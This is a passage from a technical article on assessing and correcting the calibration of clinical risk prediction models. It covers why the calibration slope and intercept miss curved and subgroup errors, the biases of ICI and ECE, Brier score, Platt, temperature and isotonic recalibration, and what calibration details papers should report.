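Such errors can lead to harmful decisions. If doctors treat everyone with a predicted risk of at least 20%, they will treat the group with a predicted risk of 30%, in which 17 patients have the disease and 83 don't. A threshold of 20% implies that one unnecessary treatment does a quarter as much harm as one necessary treatment does good (0.2/0.8). The net benefit of treating this group is 17 − 83/4, or about −3.8, so it would be better not to treat them.

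The errors could be much larger without changing the slope or intercept. If the observed rates were 21.6%, 0%, 100% and 78.4%, the slope would still be 1 and the intercept 0, but the average error would be 21 percentage points.

### Why flexible learners are more exposed

The slope and intercept fully describe a model's miscalibration only if the true log-odds are a straight-line function of the predicted log-odds. Several common faults produce a straight line. For example, undersampling the non-events adds a constant to every log-odds, and a softmax temperature multiplies every log-odds by a constant. Overfitting in a correctly specified logistic regression also leaves the relationship roughly straight.

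A random forest's errors needn't follow a straight line, because a forest averages probabilities rather than log-odds. Suppose half of all cases have the event, and a fifth of the cases in every leaf are unlike the rest and have this average risk of 50%. The forest then predicts 0.8 times the true risk plus 0.1:

| True risk | Forest's prediction | Local slope up to the next row |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.8% | 4.0 |
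| 10% | 18% | 1.6 |
| 30% | 34% | 1.3 |
| 50% | 50% | |

No single slope can describe this curve. The fitted slope depends on how many cases fall in each part of the curve, and it can come out at 1 if noise makes some predictions too extreme.

Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau (2020), in *Model-based ROC (mROC) curve*, measured how often the usual tests detect curved errors of this kind. In one of their simulations, the true log-odds X followed a standard normal distribution and the model predicted log-odds of X³/3. The model predicted 58% for a case with a true risk of 73%, and 94% for one with a true risk of 88%. The calibration slope stayed close to 1. With 1,000 cases, the joint test of slope and intercept detected the miscalibration in only 22% of the simulated data sets, compared with more than 99% for the Hosmer–Lemeshow test.

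Logistic regression can have the same problem if its form is wrong. Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, simulated outcomes whose log-odds were x + 0.5x², then fitted regressions without the squared term. With 1,000 development cases, the predictions were wrong by 8 percentage points on average. The slope and intercept should still be near 1 and 0 on new cases, because maximum likelihood makes them exactly 1 and 0 on the training data, and they should change little with one predictor and 1,000 cases. A flexible learner could have learned the curve, but its own distortions can take almost any shape.

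Nonlinear calibration errors may be uncommon in some kinds of model. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* compared 11 calibration tests on simulated data. The joint test of slope and intercept detected miscalibration about 40% of the time when the average error was 1 percentage point, and about 98% of the time when it was 5 points. Two tests designed to detect nonlinear errors did almost exactly as well. But the study included no random forests, and logistic regression had already recalibrated the scores of its only boosted trees, so the result may not apply to flexible models that haven't been recalibrated.

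### Opposite errors in two subgroups

Errors can also cancel among cases with the same prediction. Gatti (2026), in *Assessing model calibration with boosting trees*, gives an example with three groups and a numerical outcome. Dividing the numbers by 20 turns them into probabilities:

| Group | Share of cases | True risk | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 25% | 30% | 40% |
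| C | 25% | 50% | 40% |

Exactly 40% of the cases with a predicted risk of 40% have the event. The slope is 1, the intercept is 0 and the calibration curve lies on the diagonal. But the predictions are 10 percentage points too high for everyone in group B and 10 percentage points too low for everyone in group C. If doctors treated patients with a predicted risk above 35%, they would treat all of group B unnecessarily.

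Gatti gives exact conditions for these levels of calibration. Write E for the average over the population, p for the prediction and X for the predictors. A model is strongly calibrated if

E[(Y − p) · g(X)] = 0 for every function g of the predictors

It is moderately calibrated (Gatti's term is "auto-calibrated") if

E[(Y − p) · h(p)] = 0 for every function h of the prediction

A slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 guarantee the second condition for only two functions, h(p) = 1 and h(p) = logit(p), so they can't establish moderate calibration, let alone strong.

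A slope of 1 establishes neither moderate nor strong calibration in Van Calster and colleagues' hierarchy, but some papers claim otherwise. Ebrahim's master's thesis on logistic regression, *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms* (2026), states that the slope assesses "strong calibration", which it defines as agreement at every predicted probability. Van Calster and colleagues call this moderate calibration. The thesis later acknowledges that the slope and intercept can both be ideal for a model that leaves out a squared term or an interaction. Ebrahim's later simulation of tabular foundation models avoids the mistake by using the slope and intercept only for weak calibration.

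In *X-CAL*, Goldstein, Han and colleagues (2021) make a similar point about models that predict the time until an event. They fit a straight line to the calibration curve itself and draw curves that no well-calibrated model could produce but whose best-fitting line has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0.

An analyst can look for errors in subgroups by drawing a separate calibration curve for each one, as Van Calster and colleagues do for women before and after menopause in the ADNEX data. This works only for subgroups that the analyst thinks to check and that contain enough cases. Gatti proposes a more automatic search that divides the unseen data into two parts. It uses boosted trees to search for a pattern in the model's errors in one part, then applies a statistical test to check whether the same pattern appears in the other. The test had high power on a large synthetic set of motor insurance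 data. Using the predictors also helped in the simulation of tabular foundation models. When the average error was 1 point, a test that used them detected it 56% of the time, compared with about 40% for the best tests that used only predictions and outcomes.

### Calibration curves

A calibration curve shows where in their range a model's predictions are too high or too low. The simplest version sorts the cases into five or ten equal-sized groups and plots each group's event rate against its average prediction. Another version smooths the outcomes with a method such as loess, which estimates the event rate at each prediction from the cases with similar predictions. ADNEX's curve lies almost entirely above the diagonal, so its predictions were too low over nearly the whole range.

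Grouped and smoothed calibration plots both depend on the analyst's choices. Changing the groups can change how well calibrated a model looks, and one group may contain cases with very different predictions. A smoothed curve depends on the amount of smoothing and is least reliable at the ends, where there are few cases. It also needs a confidence band, because even a perfectly calibrated model's curve deviates from the diagonal by chance.

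The calibration belt, another method that Ebrahim's thesis describes, adds powers of the predicted log-odds, L, to the calibration regression:

logit P(Y = 1) = γ₀ + γ₁L + γ₂L² + … + γₘLᵐ

On external data, the procedure starts with a straight line and adds one power at a time until the next power doesn't significantly improve the fit. It then draws 80% and 95% confidence bands around the curve. In one external validation, the 95% band showed that predictions below 13% were too low and those above 42% were too high.

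Even this method would miss the errors in the four groups of 100 cases each. The errors are symmetrical, so adding L² doesn't improve the fit, and the procedure stops at the straight line without trying L³, which would. A plain plot of the four observed rates would show these errors, so the belt is better used alongside a grouped or smoothed curve than in place of one.

### Summarising the curve in one number

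Lane notes that the slope and intercept are harder to use in automatic comparisons of recalibration methods because they require looking at more than one value. Two other measures each give a single number, which is convenient for comparing many models. The integrated calibration index (ICI) is the average absolute distance between the predictions and the smoothed calibration curve. The expected calibration error (ECE), which is more common in machine learning, is the average absolute difference between the predicted and observed rates in each group of cases, weighted by group size.

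For ADNEX, the ICI was 0.094 and the ECE 0.091. Its average prediction was 0.090 too low, so almost all of the error was in the same direction. The four-group model also has an ECE of 0.09, but its errors cancel. Adding a constant to the log-odds would fix most of ADNEX's miscalibration and none of the four-group model's. Neither the ICI nor the ECE distinguishes between the two cases.

The ECE also depends on the grouping. If an analyst merges the four groups into two, the average predictions are 20% and 80% and the observed rates are 16% and 84%, so the ECE falls from 0.09 to 0.04. If the analyst merges all four groups into one, the ECE is 0.

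Less obviously, the ICI tends to be too high, especially in small samples. Sadatsafavi and colleagues explain that at any point on the curve, the estimated error is sometimes above the true error and sometimes below it. If the true error is close to zero, some of the estimates have the wrong sign, and taking absolute values stops them from cancelling the others. At one point in their example, the true error is 0.010 but the expected absolute value of the estimate is 0.025. At another, the true error is 0.045 and the expected absolute value is only 0.047, because few estimates have the wrong sign.

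If the estimated error follows a normal distribution with mean e and standard error σ, its expected absolute value is

σ · √(2/π) · exp(−e² / (2σ²)) + e · (2Φ(e/σ) − 1)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A true error of 0.010 gives an expected value of 0.025 when the standard error is about 0.03. At that standard error, a perfectly calibrated model would have an expected value of 0.024, so the estimate could hardly distinguish between the two.

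The ICI is an average of these absolute errors over all cases. Sadatsafavi and colleagues measured its bias with data from the heart-attack trial that Riley and colleagues also used. They developed one model on 8,830 patients and another on only 500 of them, then tested both on samples of different sizes. They repeated this 100 times. These are the average ICIs in percentage points, before and after a correction for the bias:

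| Test patients | Model from 8,830 patients: raw | Corrected | Model from 500 patients: raw | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.30 | 0.67 | 1.94 | 1.44 |
| 2,000 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 1.70 | 1.55 |
| 8,000 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 1.64 | 1.60 |
| 32,000 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 1.59 | 1.58 |

The models were the same in every row, but the better model's raw ICI was three times as high with 500 test patients as with 32,000. A perfectly calibrated model would have had an ICI of about 1.20 with 500 patients. The bias also made the two models look more alike. The worse model's error was 3.6 times the better model's with 32,000 patients, but appeared to be only 1.5 times as large with 500.

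This bias can distort fairness checks, because a model that is equally well calibrated in two ethnic groups tends to have a higher ICI in the smaller one. The bias also makes ordinary bootstrap confidence intervals exclude 0 even if the model is perfectly calibrated, because the estimated ICI is practically always positive.

The correction in the table multiplies all the estimated errors by one factor between 0 and 1. This is the factor at which the expected ICI would equal the observed ICI if the shrunken errors were the true ones. In simulations with perfectly calibrated models, the correction reduced the bias by 52% to 66%, depending on the smoothing method. When a model was clearly miscalibrated, it sometimes overcorrected and slightly increased the typical error of the estimate.

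### Brier score and log loss

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the 0/1 outcome. Like the log loss, it needs no grouping or smoothing. Both are strictly proper, which means that only the true probabilities give the best expected score. Errors in subgroups therefore worsen the expected score even when a calibration curve misses them. In Gatti's example, the expected Brier score is 0.165 for the model's predictions and 0.160 for the true risks.

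Van Calster and colleagues also class the ICI and ECE as strictly proper. That doesn't fit their definition, since the model in Gatti's example has a true ICI of 0 although half of its predictions are wrong.

The Brier score and log loss are weak checks on calibration because they mix it with discrimination. The four-group model has a Brier score of 0.144. Replacing its predictions with the observed rates would lower the score only to 0.134, so an average error of 9 points accounts for about 0.01 of it. A score of 0.144 therefore can't show whether a model is miscalibrated or discriminates a little less well.

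The scores also depend on how common the event is. If 1% of patients have the event, predicting 1% for everyone gives a Brier score of about 0.01. This looks far better than ADNEX's 0.133, although the predictions can't distinguish between any two patients. Log loss is infinite if a model predicts a probability of 0 for a case that has the event, so the result can depend on how the software clips predictions. Both scores are most useful for comparing models on the same data.

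Spiegelhalter's test uses the Brier score to check calibration specifically. It compares the score with the value expected if the predicted probabilities were correct. This is equivalent to checking whether the errors sum to zero when weighted by 1 − 2p. For the four-group model, the test statistic is −0.56, well within the ±1.96 limits for significance, so this test also fails to detect the problem.

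### Drop the name, or demote the numbers?

Stevens and Poppe propose replacing the name "calibration slope" with "the Cox slope" or "Cox's measure of spread". They accept that the existing name is deeply embedded and suggest, as a more modest step, phrases such as "the coefficient of our logistic calibration analysis", which they admit are inconveniently long. Above all, they recommend that nobody report the slope or the intercept as the only measure of calibration.

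Van Calster and colleagues keep the name and use the slope and intercept to check weak calibration. Their guidance in *The Lancet Digital Health*, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), assesses 32 measures and recommends reporting the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of the predictions for events and non-events. The preprint rates the slope, intercept, ICI and ECE as "not inadvisable, but not essential either", and describes the calibration plot as by far the most insightful way to assess calibration.

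The disagreement matters most for internal validation. Van Calster and colleagues prefer a plot there too, but they accept the slope alone as a sign of overfitting, because the average prediction of a properly developed model should be close to the event rate. Stevens and Poppe want researchers to check this rather than assume it, particularly for algorithms other than regression. Undersampling supports their view, because it can push the intercept far from 0 even if the test cases come from the same population as the training cases. Computing the intercept takes one more line of code, so there is little reason to leave it out.

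Publishing the calibration curve would probably help more than renaming the slope. A paper that reported only a "Cox slope" of 0.93 for ADNEX would still omit the 23% excess of malignant tumours. The slope and intercept remain useful beside the curve, especially in small studies, because researchers can estimate two numbers from a sample more precisely than the shape of a whole curve.

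## Correcting a model and reporting the result

An analyst can often correct a poor calibration slope or intercept without retraining the model, by adjusting the log-odds of its predictions with one or two numbers and converting the result back to probabilities. The analyst has to estimate those numbers from cases the model has not seen, because the slope measured on a flexible model's training data can lead to a correction in the wrong direction.

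### Corrections with one or two numbers

The mildest correction adds the calibration intercept a to every log-odds L:

logit(q) = a + L

Adding a constant a to each predicted log-odds multiplies the odds by e^a. This correction suits a model whose odds are all wrong by the same factor, such as one trained on artificially balanced classes.

Temperature scaling, a popular correction for neural networks, changes the spread of the predictions instead. Like the built-in temperature of TabICLv2, it divides every log-odds by a number T, but the analyst estimates T from new data:

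logit(q) = L / T

For a yes/no outcome, temperature scaling corrects the slope without adding an intercept. The temperature T equals 1/b, where b is the slope from a logistic regression of the outcome on L with no intercept. This b matches the calibration slope only if the intercept α, estimated jointly with the calibration slope, is 0.

Logistic recalibration uses both numbers from the free fit:

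logit(q) = α + b · L

Machine-learning researchers know logistic recalibration as Platt scaling. Platt devised his method in 1999 for support vector machines, whose scores are not probabilities. It fits a logistic curve to the scores to convert them into probabilities. If the scores are log-odds, the two methods are essentially the same.

Suppose a hospital tests a model on 400 of its patients. The model predicts 20% for half of them and 80% for the other half, but the event occurs in 20% of the first group and 50% of the second. The intercept-only fit gives a = −0.936, the fit without an intercept gives b = 0.447 (T = 2.24), and the free fit gives α = −0.693 and b = 0.5. The table shows how each correction changes the predictions for the two groups and for a new patient with a prediction of 90% (log-odds 2.197).

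| Correction | Group at 20% | Group at 80% | New patient's log-odds | New patient's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept only | 9% | 61% | 2.197 − 0.936 = 1.261 | 78% |
| Temperature | 35% | 65% | 2.197 / 2.24 = 0.981 | 73% |
| Logistic recalibration | 20% | 50% | −0.693 + 0.5 × 2.197 = 0.405 | 60% |

The predictions for the first group were already right. Shifting the intercept makes them too low, and temperature scaling makes them too high because it can only move predictions towards or away from 50%. Only the correction that adjusts both the slope and the intercept fits both groups.

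Temperature scaling's lack of an intercept also matters in practice. In *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025), correcting both slope and intercept noticeably improved on standard temperature scaling, on average across 2,184 experiments with yes/no outcomes. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), a study of models that predict which telecom customers will leave, found that temperature scaling failed on tree ensembles trained with class weights. The study attributes the failure to the two separate peaks in the ensembles' predictions. Class weights also tend to shift the intercept, which temperature scaling cannot correct.

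Platt scaling can go wrong if the analyst applies it to probabilities instead of log-odds. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026) test both versions in *CalArena*. They take the probability version from scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, and call the log-odds version more natural. Shaker and Hüllermeier point out that a logistic curve fitted to probabilities can't leave every probability unchanged, even if they are all already correct. Suppose a model correctly predicts 10%, 50% and 90% for three groups of equal size. The fitted curve is logit(q) = 5.49 · (p − 0.5), where p is the original probability and q is the rescaled one. It matches all three groups exactly but changes a correct prediction of 99% to 94%.

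### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes no formula for the correction. It sorts the cases by predicted probability and finds the corrected values q that minimise Σ (q − y)², where y is the outcome, requiring only that q never falls as the original prediction rises. The usual algorithm starts from the outcomes and averages neighbours that are in the wrong order.

Suppose six cases have predictions of 5%, 10%, 30%, 40%, 70% and 80% and outcomes of 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. Only the third and fourth outcomes are in the wrong order, so isotonic regression averages them, and the corrected predictions are 0%, 0%, 50%, 50%, 100% and 100%. With thousands of cases, the method can fit almost any rising curve, including the one that results from averaging the trees in a random forest. With few cases, it can give predictions of 0% or 100% just because a handful of outcomes happened to agree.

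Smoother corrections avoid these jumps. In nearly 2,000 experiments, Berta and colleagues found that smooth corrections outperformed those that sort predictions into bins, and that general-purpose learners such as boosted trees were not competitive as correction methods. In *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, a more flexible quadratic correction did about as well as the slope and intercept with few cases to fit it on, and better with more. In the customer study, however, isotonic regression was the best method for four of the five classifiers.

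### What a correction leaves unchanged

Logistic recalibration with a positive slope keeps every case in the same order, so the AUC stays the same. A negative slope reverses the order, which is a reason to rebuild the model rather than correct it. Isotonic regression can change the AUC slightly because it creates ties.

Logistic recalibration can't remove curved errors either. It would not change the four-group model, which already has a slope of 1 and an intercept of 0 despite an average error of 9 percentage points. Isotonic regression would replace that model's predictions of 10%, 30%, 70% and 90% with the observed rates of 15%, 17%, 83% and 85%.

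A correction that uses only the prediction can't help when two subgroups have the same prediction but different risks, as in Gatti's example, because it gives both groups the same new value. *One Goodness-of-Fit Test Is Not Enough* (2026) proves this within a more general result about large samples. A correction removes only the systematic errors it is flexible enough to fit, so a simpler one leaves some of them behind. Fixing errors among cases with the same prediction requires retraining the model or getting more information about each case.

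### The corrected slope is 1 by construction

If an analyst fits logistic recalibration to a data set and recomputes the slope and intercept on the same data, the slope will be exactly 1 and the intercept exactly 0, as they are for any maximum-likelihood logistic regression on its training data.

Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated the ADNEX model for ovarian tumours on the same 894 women they had used to test it:

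| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration slope | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Calibration intercept | 0.81 | 0.00 |
| Integrated calibration index | 0.094 | 0.014 |
| Brier score | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| AUC | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Net benefit at a 10% threshold | 0.443 | 0.444 |
| Accuracy at a 10% threshold | 79% | 69% |

The first two rows would have had these values whatever the women's outcomes. The improvements in the calibration index and Brier score are probably real, since fitting two parameters to data with 434 cancers causes little overfitting. The calibration regression has a χ² of about 565 and one parameter besides its intercept, so Van Houwelingen and le Cessie's shrinkage formula gives an expected slope of 1 − 1/565, or 0.998, on new women from the same population. In the earlier example with only 30 cases, χ² is 7.7 and the expected slope after correction is 0.87.

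Accuracy fell because recalibration raised most of the predicted probabilities, which put more women above the 10% threshold for advanced surgery. The published sensitivity and specificity imply that the corrected model would select 13 more women with cancer and 105 more without it. A 10% threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one, or 117 for 13 cancers, so the change is slightly worthwhile. Accuracy doesn't reflect this benefit because it counts a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation equally.

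The analyst needs a third data set to judge a corrected model. In *Predicting Donor Kidney Discard Using Machine Learning*, Schliephacke, Schult and colleagues (2026) fitted their models on 2,773 German organ donors, fitted the correction on another 490, and tested the result on 817 more. Platt scaling improved the calibration of the tree-based models and the neural networks, while logistic regression was already well calibrated. They also used the 490 donors to decide when to stop training and where to set the classification threshold. The predictions used to fit the correction were therefore not entirely out-of-sample, but this doesn't compromise the final test.

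If there are too few cases for a third set, the analyst can use cross-validation instead. The analyst estimates α and b on nine-tenths of the correction data, applies them to the remaining tenth, and repeats this until every case has a corrected prediction that its own outcome did not influence. The analyst then estimates the final α and b from all the correction data.

### 100 local patients or 500?

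*Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, the October 2026 simulation study that compares pretrained networks with a penalised logistic regression (FLIC), also tested how much local data a correction needs. It corrected each model on 100 or 500 new patients by shifting the intercept, by logistic recalibration or by isotonic regression. It then measured the average distance between the predictions and the smoothed true risk. Two data sets of real patients, whose true risks nobody knows, show what happens when the population changes. These are results for logistic recalibration, in percentage points:

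| Model | Local patients | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLIC, developed on 200 patients, 3% event rate | 500 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| TabPFN-3.5, developed on 500 patients, 10% event rate | 100 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| FLIC and pretrained networks, stroke patients in other countries | 500 | 20–22 | 1.4–2.3 |
| FLIC and pretrained networks, a sicker group of sepsis patients | 500 | 12–14 | 2.5–3.3 |

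Logistic recalibration with 500 local patients corrected models that had been poorly calibrated. With 100 local patients, even shifting the intercept worsened the calibration of models developed on 500 patients. Isotonic regression performed worst of the three methods at both sample sizes.

Recalibration also made good models worse. For FLIC, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 developed on 3,000 patients, logistic recalibration on 500 more from the same population added 0.4 to 1.1 points of error. At a 10% event rate, FLIC's error before recalibration was only 0.6 to 0.9 points. The correction replaced a slope and intercept based on 3,000 patients with estimates from 500. Adding the 500 patients to the development data and refitting the model would probably work better.

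### Correcting a random forest

These are the average scores from the 30 real data sets on which Shaker and Hüllermeier compared tuning with correction (lower is better):

| Forest | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Default settings | 0.340 | 0.086 |
| Default settings, five times as many trees | 0.303 | 0.085 |
| Tuned | 0.302 | 0.088 |
| Platt scaling | 0.292 | 0.090 |
| Isotonic regression | 1.022 | 0.096 |

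The corrections seem to have been applied to the tuned forest, because the corrected models' accuracy closely follows the tuned forest's across data sets. If so, Platt scaling slightly improved the log loss and slightly worsened the Brier score. Isotonic regression did badly on both and, judging by its log loss, seems to have made many confident mistakes. The averages need some caution because tuning went wrong on one data set and cut accuracy there from 93% to 72%.

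The comparison put flexible corrections at a disadvantage because each correction was fitted to only a tenth of the data, which was 13 of the 130 cases in the smallest data set. In a separate simulation, Shaker and Hüllermeier varied the amount of correction data. Platt scaling needed less of it than isotonic regression, which performed poorly with little data but strongly with plenty. Even with as many cases for the correction as for training, no method brought the error in the probabilities as low as tuning did.

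It therefore makes sense to tune a forest on log loss first and correct it only if the slope or intercept is still off. Out-of-bag predictions can supply the data for the correction. Shaker and Hüllermeier cite a 2019 comparison in which out-of-bag predictions generally worked better than a separate calibration set, which takes cases away from training. They also cite two studies in which correcting the whole forest worked better than correcting each tree before averaging.

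### Deciding whether to correct

A correction is worth making if it removes more error than it adds. In large samples, estimating k numbers from m cases adds about k/(2m) to the average log loss on new cases. Leaving the model uncorrected adds λ/(2m), where λ is the squared distance between the true values of those k numbers and their ideal values, measured in standard errors. The correction therefore helps on average if λ > k.

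For the slope alone, k is 1, so the true slope must be more than one standard error from 1 for correction to help. The analyst has only an estimate, and chance adds about 1 on average to its squared distance from 1, measured in standard errors. The break-even point for the estimate is therefore a squared distance of 2, or about 1.4 standard errors. A 95% confidence interval excludes 1 only when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors away, so correcting only then is somewhat cautious.

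This explains most of the simulation's results. At an event rate of 10%, the standard error with 100 patients is roughly 0.32 for the slope and 0.35 for the intercept. With 500 patients, these fall to roughly 0.14 and 0.16. Correcting the slope with 100 patients helps only if the true slope is below about 0.68 or above about 1.32, and most models developed on 500 patients had slopes closer to 1 than that. In the stroke data, the correction helped greatly because the intercepts were between −1.1 and −1.5, many standard errors from 0.

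| Finding on unseen cases | Action |
|---|---|
| The cases come from the same population as a large development sample | Keep the model, or add the cases and refit it |
| Both intervals include the ideal values | Keep the model |
| Only the intercept's interval excludes its ideal value | Shift the intercept |
| The slope's interval excludes 1, with about 500 cases or more | Use logistic recalibration |
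| The slope's interval excludes 1, with fewer cases | Collect more cases, and meanwhile shift the intercept if its interval excludes 0 |
| The curve still bends after logistic recalibration, with thousands of cases | Try a smooth flexible correction or isotonic regression |
| The slope is 0 or negative | Rebuild the model |

Parts of this rule are matters of judgement. The 95% level is a convention, and a hospital that loses little from a poor correction could act on weaker evidence. The figure of 500 comes from Ebrahim, who recommends at least that many local patients when the development sample is small or the population differs. However, Ebrahim tested only 100 and 500. The "thousands" in the table is a rough guess. An interval may include 1 only because it is wide, so keeping the model doesn't mean it is well calibrated.

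Significance tests can't replace a check on new data. Ebrahim tried a rule that recalibrated a model when the joint test of slope and intercept detected miscalibration, then flagged the model if a second test still found errors. The flags were right about 87% of the time, but only about half of the models that were recalibrated and not flagged were adequately calibrated.

### What to report

A reader can interpret a slope and intercept only if the paper gives these details:

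- where the predictions came from (training data, cross-validation, bootstrap, held-out cases or an external population), and whether the researchers repeated variable selection and tuning in every resample
- the number of cases and the number of events
- the calibration slope with its 95% confidence interval
- the calibration intercept with its interval, and whether the slope was fixed at 1 or estimated together with it
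- how many predictions were exactly 0 or 1, and the value of ε used to clip them
- a calibration curve with a confidence band, and a histogram of the predictions
- any rebalancing of the classes before training
- any correction, with its formula, the cases used to fit it and the separate cases used to test it

These details belong in the calibration part of a report that follows TRIPOD+AI, the 2024 reporting guideline for clinical prediction models that use regression or machine learning. Van Calster and colleagues recommend the TRIPOD checklists for reporting a study's aims, methods, results and interpretation, and Ebrahim cites TRIPOD+AI as guidance to report calibration for every clinical prediction model. The list here is narrower than those checklists and covers what a reader needs to recompute the slope and intercept or compare them with those in another paper.

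For the earlier example with 300 cases, most of this fits into one sentence: "In 300 patients (150 events) from a hospital that contributed no development data, the calibration slope was 0.63 (95% CI 0.47 to 0.79) and the calibration intercept, estimated with the slope fixed at 1, was 0.00 (−0.30 to 0.30); no predictions needed clipping, and the calibration curve is in Figure 2."
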